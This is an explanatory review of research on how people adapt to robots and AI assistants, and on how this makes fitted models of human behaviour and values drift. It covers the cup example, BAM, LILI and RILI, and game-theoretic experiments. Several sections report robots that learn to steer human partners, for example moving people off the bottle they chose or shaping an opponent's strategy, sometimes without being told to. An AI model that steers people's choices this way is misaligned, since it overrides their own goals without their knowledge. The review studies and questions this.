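# How people adapt to robots and AI assistants, and what that does to models of human behaviour and values

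## How does a model of human behaviour go out of date once it is deployed?

Machines that work with people need to predict what people will do. A driver-assistance system has to anticipate whether the driver will brake, a recommender estimates which film a viewer will pick, and the companies that train chatbots use people's ratings to work out which answers people want. Each relies on a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take, given the situation and what the person wants. Engineers usually fit the model to data from before deployment, when people have not yet started using the system. Once people use the system, they respond to it. They may brake later, rephrase their requests or pick different films because of it, and the fitted model describes them less and less well. This growing mismatch is model drift.

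Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when their large statistical models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that the equations in such models summarise how firms and households make decisions, and that those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, the equations change too. A model that has made excellent short-term forecasts can therefore be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy. Putting a robot in a kitchen or a chatbot in an office is the same kind of change for the people who work there.

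### From choices to values

Researchers represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a higher number the more the person wants it. "Values" here means this function. A policy is a rule for what an agent, human or machine, does in each situation. People slip, hurry and overlook things, so they don't always follow the best policy for their reward function. If they did, the function alone would be enough to predict them. Because they don't, a human model has to allow for choices that are not the best available.

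The usual way of leaving that room is the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general version. In the simplest case, a person with reward function r picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have picked, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) is a scale that sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. With two options, only the difference between their rewards matters.

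A reward learner runs this formula backwards, observing choices and inferring the reward function that would make them likely. Jeon and colleagues apply the method even to switching a robot off, which they treat as a choice between letting it finish what it was doing and making it stop. They also justify the formula on the grounds that, if all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best on average, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for richer models of how people reason, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann model as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes chatbots to people's ratings, and notes that developers usually treat β as fixed.

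A static learner is a reward learner that keeps its pre-deployment human model and assumes that values stay fixed. A very small example shows how it goes wrong.

### Two cups and a robot

A person chooses between two cups on the kitchen counter each morning. The left cup has a reward of 1, the right cup has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The exponential of 1 is 2.72 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the person takes the left cup with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. A learner that watches these choices can recover the preference from the odds of left against right, which are 0.73 to 0.27, or 2.72 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, so the learner correctly infers that the left cup is better by one unit.

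Now a robot joins the kitchen. It reaches first for the right cup, and its arm gets in the way of the left one, so taking the left cup now takes the person two units of effort. The person likes the left cup as much as before, but the value of taking it is now 1 − 2 = −1, compared with 0 for the right cup. The exponential of −1 is 0.37, so the probability of taking the left cup falls to 0.37 / (0.37 + 1) = 0.27.

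A static learner has no term for the effort of leaning round the robot, because nobody had to do so when engineers fitted the model. The logarithm of the odds, 0.27 to 0.73, is about −1, so the learner infers that the person prefers the right cup by one unit, when in fact they prefer the left.

More data make the learner more confident in the false hypothesis. Suppose it starts with even odds on "left is better by one" and "right is better by one", and the second is false. Each right cup the person takes multiplies the odds in favour of the false hypothesis by 2.72, and each left cup divides them by 2.72. If the person takes the right cup on seven of the first ten mornings with the robot and the left cup on the other three, the odds reach about 55 to 1 for the false hypothesis. After twenty mornings at the same rate, they are about 3,000 to 1.

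A learner that knew about the two units of effort could add them back and arrive at the right answer. It would have to get that figure from somewhere other than these choices, though. A person who had really come to prefer the right cup by one unit, and who had no robot in the way, would also take the left cup with probability 0.27. (Seeing what the person takes when the robot is away is one test that could separate the two.)

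### What can change in the person

Effort is only one of the things a new machine can alter. At least six are worth keeping apart:

- Beliefs about the machine: a cook who has seen the robot drop a plate stops handing it the glasses.
- Skill: someone who has used a chatbot for a month knows to paste in the whole email and not describe it.
- Effort and cost: a shopper buys the brand on the first screen because finding the usual one takes four more taps.
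- Habit: a driver no longer looks over the shoulder, because the blind-spot light has always come on.
- Tactics towards the learner: a listener skips a children's song they enjoy, so that the music service will not play twenty more.
- Values: a listener who came for pop has grown to love jazz, and would now choose it from any record shelf.

Only the jazz lover's values change, meaning that this person now ranks the outcomes themselves differently. In the other cases, people adapt their behaviour but still want the same things.

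These changes affect different parts of the choice formula. New beliefs alter the reward a person expects from an option, and effort is subtracted from that reward. Skill can alter what an option leads to, or how reliably the person finds the best one, which β represents. Habit fits the formula badly because the formula assumes that people weigh their options each time, at least roughly. Tactics also fit badly, because the listener who skips the song does so to influence next week's playlist, not to change what plays now. A static learner can adjust only r, so it will treat any change in the person as a change in what they want, or as a correction to its earlier estimate of what they wanted.

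People often begin with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and correct it as they work together. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) deliberately represents this as a change in the person's reward function, although it is their expectations of the robot that change. In the experiment, human-robot teams did better with this model than with policies that assumed people adapt completely. The shortcut is reasonable for planning the robot's next move, but it would be a bad way to find out what a person values.

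The six changes also overlap. Someone who has taken the right cup for a year because it was easier may go on taking it after the robot is gone, and may even have come to like it.

### Drift the system causes and drift it does not

People also change for reasons unrelated to the machine. The left cup gets chipped, or the person gives up coffee. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, use "performative drift" for changes in the data that a deployed predictive model causes, and "intrinsic drift" for all other changes. Their example of intrinsic drift is that people use public transport differently on weekdays and weekends. Lucas made a similar distinction. He thought part of the drift in economic models came from people adapting to new conditions, and allowed in a footnote that some came from elsewhere, such as new technology.

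If people changed on their own, engineers can refit the model to recent data and carry on, but if they changed because of the system, refitting changes what the system does, and people may then change again. The usual mathematics of sequential decisions assumes that the rules by which one situation leads to the next stay the same whatever policy the machine follows. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that deployment breaks this assumption because the people around the machine are part of its environment and respond to its policy. They call the result endogenous non-stationarity, which is another name for system-caused drift.

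Observation alone is not enough to tell the two kinds of drift apart. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change, whatever the cause, and both causes can be at work at once. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) finds that a model can also lose accuracy while its inputs look the same as before, because only the link between input and outcome has changed. Some detectors may raise no alarm in that case. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment instead. Their detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, flips the pattern at set intervals, and checks whether the kinds of case that the current pattern favours become more common. In simulations, longer intervals made real effects easier to detect, and false alarms occurred in 0 to 20 per cent of runs. They tested the method only on simulated and partly simulated data because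 they knew of no data set with confirmed performative drift. The method also requires giving some people arbitrary predictions, which is tolerable when a model recommends films but much less so when it controls brakes.

A human model fitted to average users could also go out of date because the mix of users changes, even if no individual does. In an Economic Index report, the AI company Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for its chatbot Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 with further controls. Learning by doing could explain the gap, but as Anthropic acknowledges, it could also arise because early adopters were more capable to begin with and disappointed users had already left.

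### One side adapting, or both

Adaptation is one-way when a person adjusts to the kitchen robot and the robot keeps the same routine whatever happens, or when a system adjusts to a person who goes on as before. In co-adaptation, the person and the machine each change in response to the other. Suppose the robot acts on its false conclusion and offers the right-hand cup every morning. The left-hand cup stays hard to reach, so the person keeps taking the right-hand one, and each morning's choice appears to confirm the robot's conclusion.

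*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes chatbot users who learn which phrasings work and how to get round the chatbot's limits, while the chatbot's responses change with its history of dealing with them. Such mutual adaptation is hard to model because people do not all respond alike. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot that earns reward when the tower it builds matches a person's. Once the robot settles on green blocks, a cooperative partner also picks green, a competitive one switches to orange, and another ignores the robot's choice. The same person may also change from one of these responses to another, so even what the robot has learned about how its partner adapts can go out of date.

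Researchers study co-adaptation less than one would expect. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI working together. In twelve, people adapted to the AI; in eight, the AI adapted to people; and in seven, each adapted to the other. In the remaining 23, neither adapted, because the designs allowed only one encounter.

### Why timescale matters

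The harm from drift depends on how fast people change compared with how often engineers collect data and refit the model. In the cup example, suppose a learner pools data from ten mornings before the robot arrived and ten mornings after. The average probability of taking the left cup is 0.5, so the learner's estimate implies that the person does not care which cup they get, even though they cared both before and after the robot arrived.

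People sometimes adapt after a single exchange. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of two email-writing models. One is at least as good as the other on routine requests and clearly better on difficult ones. The better model's first replies are so good that most users move on to difficult requests, where any model fails more often. Over two rounds, it succeeds 81 per cent of the time and the worse model 87 per cent. The example shows how a comparison can go wrong if it assumes that people will bring the same tasks to both models.

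Experimental evidence suggests that people adapt to an AI model within minutes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned each person DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, and nobody knew which they had. Those with the newer model came closer to the target. When the researchers ran the prompts written for the old model through the new one, they got only 51 per cent of the improvement. The other 49 per cent came from people writing different prompts, in sessions with a median length of 22 minutes.

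Other changes are too slow for a short trial to catch. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) note in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* that people grow less cautious with a machine as it becomes familiar, for example by leaving less room around obstacles, and give it less input as they come to trust it. They add that tiredness changes behaviour between morning and evening, and that a patient's physical abilities may improve or decline over months. A model fitted to the first two weeks of use could pass every test and still describe only how beginners behave.

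A product update can undo what people have learned about when to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has found over a year that an AI's advice is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent but introduces errors on those patients, and the doctor goes on trusting it. The researchers tested the idea in a game where people decided 150 times whether to accept an AI's recommendation or pay to work out the answer. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. When the update brought new kinds of error, the teams did worse than they would have without it, because people had to relearn when to trust the AI.

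Trivedi and colleagues observe that AI developers can change a system within days, while people's skills and routines take weeks, months or years to adapt. Users may therefore still be adjusting to one version when the next arrives. It is hard to say how often this happens, because only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed followed people beyond a single episode.

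## How do people adapt to a robot that adapts to them?

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies co-adaptation using a task in which a person and a robot carry a table through a doorway. They have to agree on which of them faces the door. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move until one of them gives way. The robot works better facing the door, because its forward sensor can then detect the exit, but a newcomer doesn't know that and may turn the table the other way. The robot will do the job less well if it always follows the person, but may lose the person's trust if it never does. The researchers wanted the robot to estimate during the task how willing its partner is to change, and to give way only if the partner won't.

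### The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model

A robot that plans this way needs a model of the person that includes how they respond to the robot. These researchers built one called the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model (BAM). In BAM, a "mode" is a complete way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise until the robot faces the door. At each step, the person follows one mode and sees the robot follow either the same mode or a different one.

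BAM assumes that the person responds only to the last k steps and treats the mode the robot followed most often in those steps as its way of doing things. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Limiting the history to k steps also keeps the robot's planning manageable, because the number of possible histories grows very fast with their length.

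When the two modes differ, the person does one of two things at the next step:

- switches to the robot's mode, with probability α
- keeps their own mode, with probability 1 − α

The number α (alpha) is the person's adaptability. Someone with α = 1 switches after a single disagreement, and someone with α = 0 never does. The full model adds a small chance of a random move, so that one odd action does not distort the estimate.

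The robot cannot observe α, so it assigns probabilities to possible values and updates them as it works. Suppose it considers five values, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and gives each a probability of 0.2, so the average value of α is 0.5. The robot and the person then disagree once, and the person keeps turning the table their own way. The probability of that is 1 − α, so the robot multiplies each 0.2 by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to one. The five probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average falls to 0.25. If the person had switched, the five probabilities would have been in reverse order, with an average of 0.75.

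The robot can therefore measure a person's adaptability by disagreeing with them, but this takes time. In a later simulation of the table task, the researchers gave the better way out a reward of 20 and the worse one 15, and reduced rewards by a tenth for each step of delay. Suppose a simplified robot can either give way now or hold out for exactly one more step. Giving way is worth 15. Holding out is worth 0.9 × (20α + 15(1 − α)), or 13.5 + 4.5α, where α is the person's adaptability. This is more than 15 only if α is above one third. At the start, the robot's average estimate of α is 0.5, so it should hold out. After one refusal the average is 0.25, so it should give way. The real robot plans over all the remaining steps with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when some facts, here the person's adaptability, are hidden.

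Unlike the static learner in the kitchen, BAM includes a term for the robot's effect on the person. But it has no reward function for the person. A mode is only a pattern of action, and the 20 and the 15 are the robot's rewards.

### Two bottles and a joystick

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) tested the approach on a real robot arm of the kind used by people with limited use of their own arms. The person steers with a joystick, and software turns its movements into motion of the arm. This changes the problem, because only the robot can move anything. The arm can override the joystick and go to whichever object its software ranks higher, whereas two people pulling a table in opposite directions get nowhere.

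To prevent that, the researchers penalised the robot for disagreeing. The better of two bottles was worth 11 points and the other 10. The robot lost up to 0.32 points for each step in which its arm seemed to head for a different bottle from the one the person wanted. Ignoring the discount for delay, three steps at the full penalty total 0.96, just under the one-point difference between the bottles, and four total 1.28, so the robot could disagree only briefly before losing more than it stood to gain.

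The researchers recruited 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. After some practice, each person said which bottle they wanted the arm to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the "better" goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. The fixed robot always went for the better goal, the follower robot worked out which bottle the person wanted and helped them get it, and the mutually adapting robot used BAM.

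With the mutually adapting robot, 12 of 16 people changed goal in at least one of the three trials, whereas 2 of 17 did so at any point with the follower robot. In the last trial with the adapting robot, 9 of the 16 steered towards the better goal, against their original choice. Only one of the people who changed goal gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

The adapting robot scored higher on performance than the follower and lower than the fixed robot, which follows almost directly from the design. Performance was the average reward for the bottle reached, and the researchers gave the higher reward to whichever bottle the person had not picked, so the score only measures how often people ended up with their second choice. It shows that the robot could move people towards a goal. Whether that made them better off depends on whether the robot knew something they didn't, such as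 that one bottle was too heavy to lift. The bottles in this experiment had no such difference.

The trust results are more informative. People rated their trust in the adapting robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for the fixed robot and not significantly different from the follower. The adapting and follower groups had only 16 or 17 people each, so the study could have missed a modest loss of trust. The researchers warned both of these groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they describe no such warning for the fixed robot, which ignored people most. Some of the distrust of the fixed robot may therefore have been surprise.

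A stubborn person does not always get the bottle they want, even with the adapting robot. In simulations, users who never adapted (α = 0) sometimes began by pushing the joystick straight ahead, which gave no clue to their goal. By the time the robot inferred that they would not change, the arm was already close to the bottle they didn't want, and it continued to that one.

### Is adaptability a trait?

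The table-carrying experiments came first and took place online, with 69 people choosing moves and watching videos of the result. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the BAM robot with one that had "cross-trained" with the person, swapping roles in practice to learn how the person preferred to do the task. People were significantly more likely to change their strategy with the BAM robot, and they did not rate its performance as worse. They also trusted it more than a robot that stuck to the best strategy whatever the person did. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) gives a p-value of 0.048 for that difference in trust, only just significant by the usual standard.

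BAM treats α as fixed for the length of a task. Two follow-up experiments give evidence on whether it stays fixed for longer. In one, 58 people did a second task in which they and the robot had to pass each other in a corridor. Those who had refused to adapt in the table task were also less likely to adapt in the corridor, so α seems to reflect the person as well as the situation. In the other, 43 people carried the table repeatedly. The researchers expected stubborn people to come to trust a robot that gave way to them, and then to adapt to it more readily. The results did not support this. A positive result would have been more interesting for model drift than the corridor finding, because the robot, by giving way, would have been changing the value it was trying to estimate.

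### What does a switch show?

A static learner given only the last trial with the bottles would infer that nine people preferred the bottle they had turned down a few minutes earlier. That might be true, but there are at least two other explanations. They might have come to believe that the robot had a good reason for going the other way, or they might have deferred to it because resisting was tiresome or seemed pointless. BAM can't distinguish these explanations because it gives all three the same α.

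*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on this, although the study was designed to test whether a robot that talks can get more people to change. The researchers reused the online table task and recruited 151 people. One robot only moved. A second could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and a third could give an instruction such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The researchers gave the third robot a separate number for compliance, the chance that a person follows a spoken command, because people may respond differently to being told what to do than to being pushed.

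With the silent robot, 60 per cent of people switched to its way of carrying the table. With the robot that claimed to know best, 79 per cent did, which was not a statistically significant difference. Everyone switched with the robot that gave instructions, though some did so after a single disagreement, before the robot had spoken. Trust in the instructing robot was within half a point of trust in the silent one on a five-point scale, but the researchers could not show this for the robot that claimed to know best.

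The robot's claim to know best got fewer people to switch than its instruction did, which suggests that most people who switched had not come to believe the robot's way was better. They could follow the instruction without believing that. Participants' comments suggest why the claim worked less well. One wrote "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether the robot "was programmed to oppose me". When the researchers dropped the words "I think" from the claim and ran the test again, 90 per cent changed, not significantly more than the earlier 79 per cent, and several people still said they did not believe it.

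So deference probably explains much of the switching, but not all of it. Some people who had heard the instruction came up with their own reasons for it, a few of them good. One thought the robot "wanted to see the doorway", which was right, and another wrote that "it was easier for me to move than for him". These people had changed their beliefs about what the robot needed, but still wanted the table out of the room.

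There is little sign that people formed new preferences. Of the twelve people who steered to the other bottle at least once, three had returned to their original choice by the last trial. The starting preferences were also slight. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and in the table task the researchers had nudged people towards the worse option by starting the table partly turned that way. A small inconvenience is enough to overturn a preference like that, and the table task had an obvious one, because the table did not move while the person and the robot disagreed. A further trial with the follower robot would have helped separate people who had come to prefer the second bottle, and would have kept choosing it, from people who had merely given in and could have gone back. The experiment ended with a questionnaire and an interview instead.

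Evidence can change a person's beliefs about a robot when a claim by the robot does not. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a summary of several years' work, presents BAM alongside the group's other main model, which represents a person's changing expectations of the robot as a changing reward function. In that second model, the person chooses the best response to the robot's last action, and with some probability learns from the outcome what the best response really is. A robot that plans with this model may fail on purpose early on to show the person what it cannot do. Someone who has watched a robot arm fail to lift a full bottle has a reason to choose a different bottle without having to trust a claim by the robot.

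According to the summary, the researchers set the robot's reward function equal to the person's when the robot only assists. When the robot has information the person lacks, they have it maximise its own, different reward function. The fact that such a robot can steer people doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to.

### Learning how a partner changes

To use BAM, an engineer has to list the modes in advance and assume that people change only by switching to the robot's mode. That is reasonable for a table that can be turned in two directions, but not for an opponent in a game, who moves away from whatever the robot did last.

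Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had the robot learn both the modes and the rule for changing them. Their method, LILI, divides time into repeated interactions, such as successive shots in air hockey. During each interaction the partner follows a hidden strategy, z, which the robot never sees. Between interactions the partner updates it:

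z(next) depends on z(now) and on what happened in this interaction

The robot learns this rule with two neural networks. The first, an encoder, takes the robot's record of the last interaction and produces a short list of numbers that represents the partner's next strategy. The second, a decoder, uses those numbers to predict what the robot will experience and how much reward it will get. When the predictions are wrong, training adjusts both networks, so the numbers come to represent whatever about the partner affects the robot's reward. A third network uses the predicted strategy to choose the robot's actions. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximize the total reward over many interactions. The robot therefore learns to accept a little less reward now if an action leads the partner to a strategy that suits the robot, even though the researchers never instructed it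 to influence anyone.

In one of their simulations, a robot has to reach a target it cannot see, somewhere on a circle. If the robot finishes inside the circle, the target moves one step clockwise for the next round, and if it finishes outside, the target moves one step counterclockwise. A robot trained only to do well in the current round learns to chase the target accurately. A robot using LILI alternates between stopping short and overshooting, to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. An earlier method, LILAC, assumes that the target moves independently of what the robot does, and a robot using it ended up going to the middle of the circle as the safest guess. LILAC accounts only for model drift that the system does not cause, while LILI also accounts for drift that the system causes.

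On a real air-hockey table, the robot defended against a second robot that always aimed away from where its last shot was blocked. The defending robot stopped 18 per cent of shots when it moved at random. A standard learning method with no model of the opponent reached 44 per cent over the last hundred shots by specialising in half of the table, while LILI reached 91 per cent. When blocks on the left earned extra reward, LILI got the opponent to shoot left 41 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for the version that optimised only for the current shot. The maximum possible was 50 per cent, because the opponent never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

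The human evidence in this paper is thin. The team had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions cut it short. They tested one expert player, who took forty shots against each of two robots. The standard method stopped 18 shots and LILI stopped 29, but this version of LILI was not trained to influence its opponent. The full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which worked against a precise robot but failed against people, whose shots were less exact. The player also aimed away from the previous block, as the robot opponent had in training, so the test shows that what LILI learned carried over to a person who followed the same rule as that opponent.

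### When a new partner follows a different rule

LILI learns a single rule for all partners, although people respond to the same robot in different ways. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) trained a robot with several simulated partners who followed different rules, and gave its encoder the last four interactions instead of only the last one. The longer record lets the robot infer which rule the current partner is using before it predicts their next move.

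For a partner with a new rule, the researchers freeze the robot's learned skill of pushing blocks across a table and retrain only the networks that predict the partner. The robot then picks the movement with the highest predicted reward from those it already knows.

They tested this with 18 people, who each built 35 towers with a robot arm. For each tower, the robot pushed four coloured blocks towards the person, some closer than others, and the person stacked them. The robot earned reward for a particular order of colours, which nobody told the participants. The researchers compared the new method with SILI, a descendant of LILI that tries to lead its partner into a constant strategy. By the last five towers, the new method earned significantly more reward. Its robot had learned to space the blocks out, so that people picked them up in a predictable order. SILI often left the blocks at similar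 distances, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

The researchers assigned the building rules because they worried that everyone would build from the bottom up. Six people built from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. Only the ends-in rule was new to the robot. If each group was split evenly between the two methods, three people tested each method on a new rule. Because they had been told which rule to follow, they were also more consistent than the partners a robot would meet in a factory.

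The towers are also a clear example of behaviour that doesn't reveal people's values. By the end, people were building the tower the robot was rewarded for, without knowing it was rewarded for a particular one. They were following the same rule as before, but the robot had rearranged the blocks. A reward learner that saw only the finished towers would wrongly infer that people preferred certain colours.

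Parekh and Losey extended the method and ran two tests against LILI. In the first, 22 people played a game of tag on a screen, hiding on a circle while a program tried to guess where. The program started from nothing and kept learning from one person to the next, for 15,000 rounds with each method, or about 680 per person. The new method caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI and, late in the experiment, more often got them to hide in the half of the circle nearer the program's starting point. In early trials people always ran to the point directly opposite the program, so here too the researchers had to create some of the variety, by limiting how far people could move at once.

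In the second test, 11 people chose blocks for a tower while a robot arm tried to choose the same ones. Both methods were trained on 10,000 interactions with simulated people, some of whom copied the robot, while others avoided its choice or ignored it. LILI could not fit one rule to all three behaviours. It reached for the middle block 86.7 per cent of the time, while the people working with it chose that block 33.6 per cent of the time. It did so because the middle block is never far from whichever one a person chooses. The new method chose the middle block about as often as people did, and it matched more of their choices than LILI did for 10 of the 11 people.

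Two details of this study deserve more attention than the averages. The first is that the one person who did better with LILI than with the new method had used a different pattern with each. With LILI they went through the blocks in turn, which was a familiar pattern. With the new method they started at the two ends and worked inwards, which was not in its training. One case proves little, but we would expect the method to do worse on a pattern it had not been trained on. The second detail is that two people liked to copy the robot's last choice. LILI nearly always took the middle block because it could not tell what people would do. These two began taking the middle block too, which made LILI's choice look like a good prediction and gave it its best scores. The kitchen robot that kept offering the right-hand cup also seemed to be right because people adapted to it.

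It matters how quickly a robot recovers when it gets an unfamiliar partner. Parekh and Losey asked people in an online survey how they would dodge the program in a game like tag, and turned the answers into four rules that the program had not been trained on. In simulation, its performance dropped with each new rule and recovered over the course of 1,000 rounds. By comparison, each person in the tower study did 30 rounds with each method. The researchers also derived a mathematical guarantee on the robot's average performance with new partners, but it holds only if those partners come from the same population as the ones in training. It doesn't cover people who invent a new way of responding or, strictly, people whose habits have changed because they have spent a year with the robot. Parekh and colleagues had given a similar warning about their earlier version, that a robot trained only with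 people who build from the top down may have no useful way of working with someone who builds from the bottom up.

### How long have researchers watched?

All these experiments are from 2022 or earlier, and each gave people only a short time with the robot. The bottle experiment gave each person three trials, and the tower study with 11 people took less than an hour. Short sessions can show that people respond to a robot and that a robot can plan for those responses, but not what happens once the novelty has gone, or how the person and the robot end up behaving if both keep adjusting.

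Two reviews suggest that this is typical. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found about 80 studies published before January 2024 in which people and machines adapt to each other. Most took place in laboratories. Of the 77 papers in their main table, 15 had fewer than ten participants and 23 reported none. The average sample was about 20 people up to 2019 and about 32 from 2020 on. Kumar, Chen and Wang judge that only eight of the papers had a sample of significant size, and they call for studies over longer periods.

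Moghaddam and Alipour found mutual adaptation in seven of the 50 works they reviewed. This share is not an estimate for the whole field, because they stopped searching when new papers no longer added new categories. The seven also differ in kind. They include a catalogue of the patterns that people and robots fall into when learning together, a method for people and a machine to teach each other to classify cases, an AI mediator that redrafts a statement as a group's opinions change, and a theory of how whole populations and AI systems change together. An engineer could therefore use very few of them to predict how one worker and one robot will behave after six months.

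Evidence is lacking on changes that appear only over time. Moghaddam and Alipour cite work suggesting that repeated AI advice can wear away the knowledge that made a person worth consulting. They propose tests in which the same partners meet repeatedly and researchers track how people's reliance on the machine changes between meetings. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds a reason to record what the robot shows people as well as what it does. When a robot displays what it has learned, its teacher adjusts the teaching, and the robot then learns from the adjusted teaching.

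Even with months of data, some changes in people's behaviour would be hard to interpret. Moghaddam and Alipour imagine a factory worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches. The worker may have learned, correctly, that the robot will stop, or may have become careless. The worker would behave the same way in both cases unless the robot did something unusual.

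## Where do a person and a machine end up when both keep adjusting?

A person and a machine that keep adjusting to each other may or may not settle into a stable pattern. *Deep mechanism design* gives the example of two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside in the same direction. According to *Game theory, learning, and control systems*, the behaviour of two learners can range from stable to chaotic, depending on the game and on how each learns. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can at least identify the points where the adjusting could stop. Experiments can then test whether people and machines reach those points.

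### A game small enough to solve by hand

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people move a mouse or a finger left and right to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The person's position is h, which runs from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. The bar also depends on m, a number that the machine sets and the person never sees. The bar is taller when the person's cost is higher. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The person's is

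½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

and the machine has a different one:

½m² + h² − hm

A player's global optimum is the pair of positions that would be best for that player if it could set both. The person's is h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is h = 0 and m = 0, so no pair of positions is best for both.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own position. With m fixed, the person's cost is lowest where its slope, h − m/3 + 2/15, is zero, so h = m/3 − 2/15. With h fixed, the slope of the machine's cost is m − h, so the machine does best by matching the person. The only pair that meets both conditions is h = m = −0.2.

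At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads, choosing what is best for it given that the other will follow with its own best reply. If the person leads, the machine will match whatever they do, so we can replace m with h in the person's cost. That leaves (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. Leading helps the person because they want m to be high and can raise it by increasing h.

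The table lists each side's cost at each point. It includes one more equilibrium, called a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side correctly predicts how the other will respond to a change and does its best given that response.

| Point | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
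| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three learning rules

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online and lasting 10 to 14 minutes. The screen and instructions were always the same, and only the machine's learning rule changed.

In the first experiment, the machine moved a fixed fraction of the way towards the person's position 60 times a second. This is gradient descent, which means repeatedly stepping in the direction that lowers the cost. The researchers tried seven fractions, from 0, where the machine stayed at −0.2, to 1, where it copied the person immediately. People's average position was not significantly different from the Nash point when the machine stayed still. When it copied them immediately, their average position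 was not significantly different from the Stackelberg point, and their costs were lower.

People could end up leading without understanding any of this. The bar shows only the effect of a person's own move when the machine hardly moves, but it shows the effect of both moves when the machine follows at once. In the second case, someone who keeps doing whatever shortens the bar will drift to the Stackelberg point. The researchers reproduced the shift with simulated people who tried a small move, gave the machine time to react and compared the results. Simulated people who considered only their own move would have stopped at the Nash point however fast the machine adjusted.

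In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people respond to changes in m. It set m to a multiple L of the person's position, starting with L = 1. In every second trial it also added a small constant to m, then compared where the person settled with and without the constant. In theory, people facing L = 1 move 0.2 to the left for each unit that m moves to the right. The machine then calculated its own best multiple given that response (1.17 in theory) and repeated the process for ten rounds. The theory predicts that L will settle at about 1.35.

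By the end, the machine's multiple and people's responses did not differ significantly from the predictions. People's positions had moved beyond the Stackelberg point but were still significantly short of the predicted one. The predicted outcome is worse for the machine than where it started, with its cost rising from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine's calculation assumed that people would keep responding as they had in the last round, but their response depends on L, so each update made the estimate out of date. The machine refitted its human model every round, and the model was accurate by the end, but using it had still left the machine worse off.

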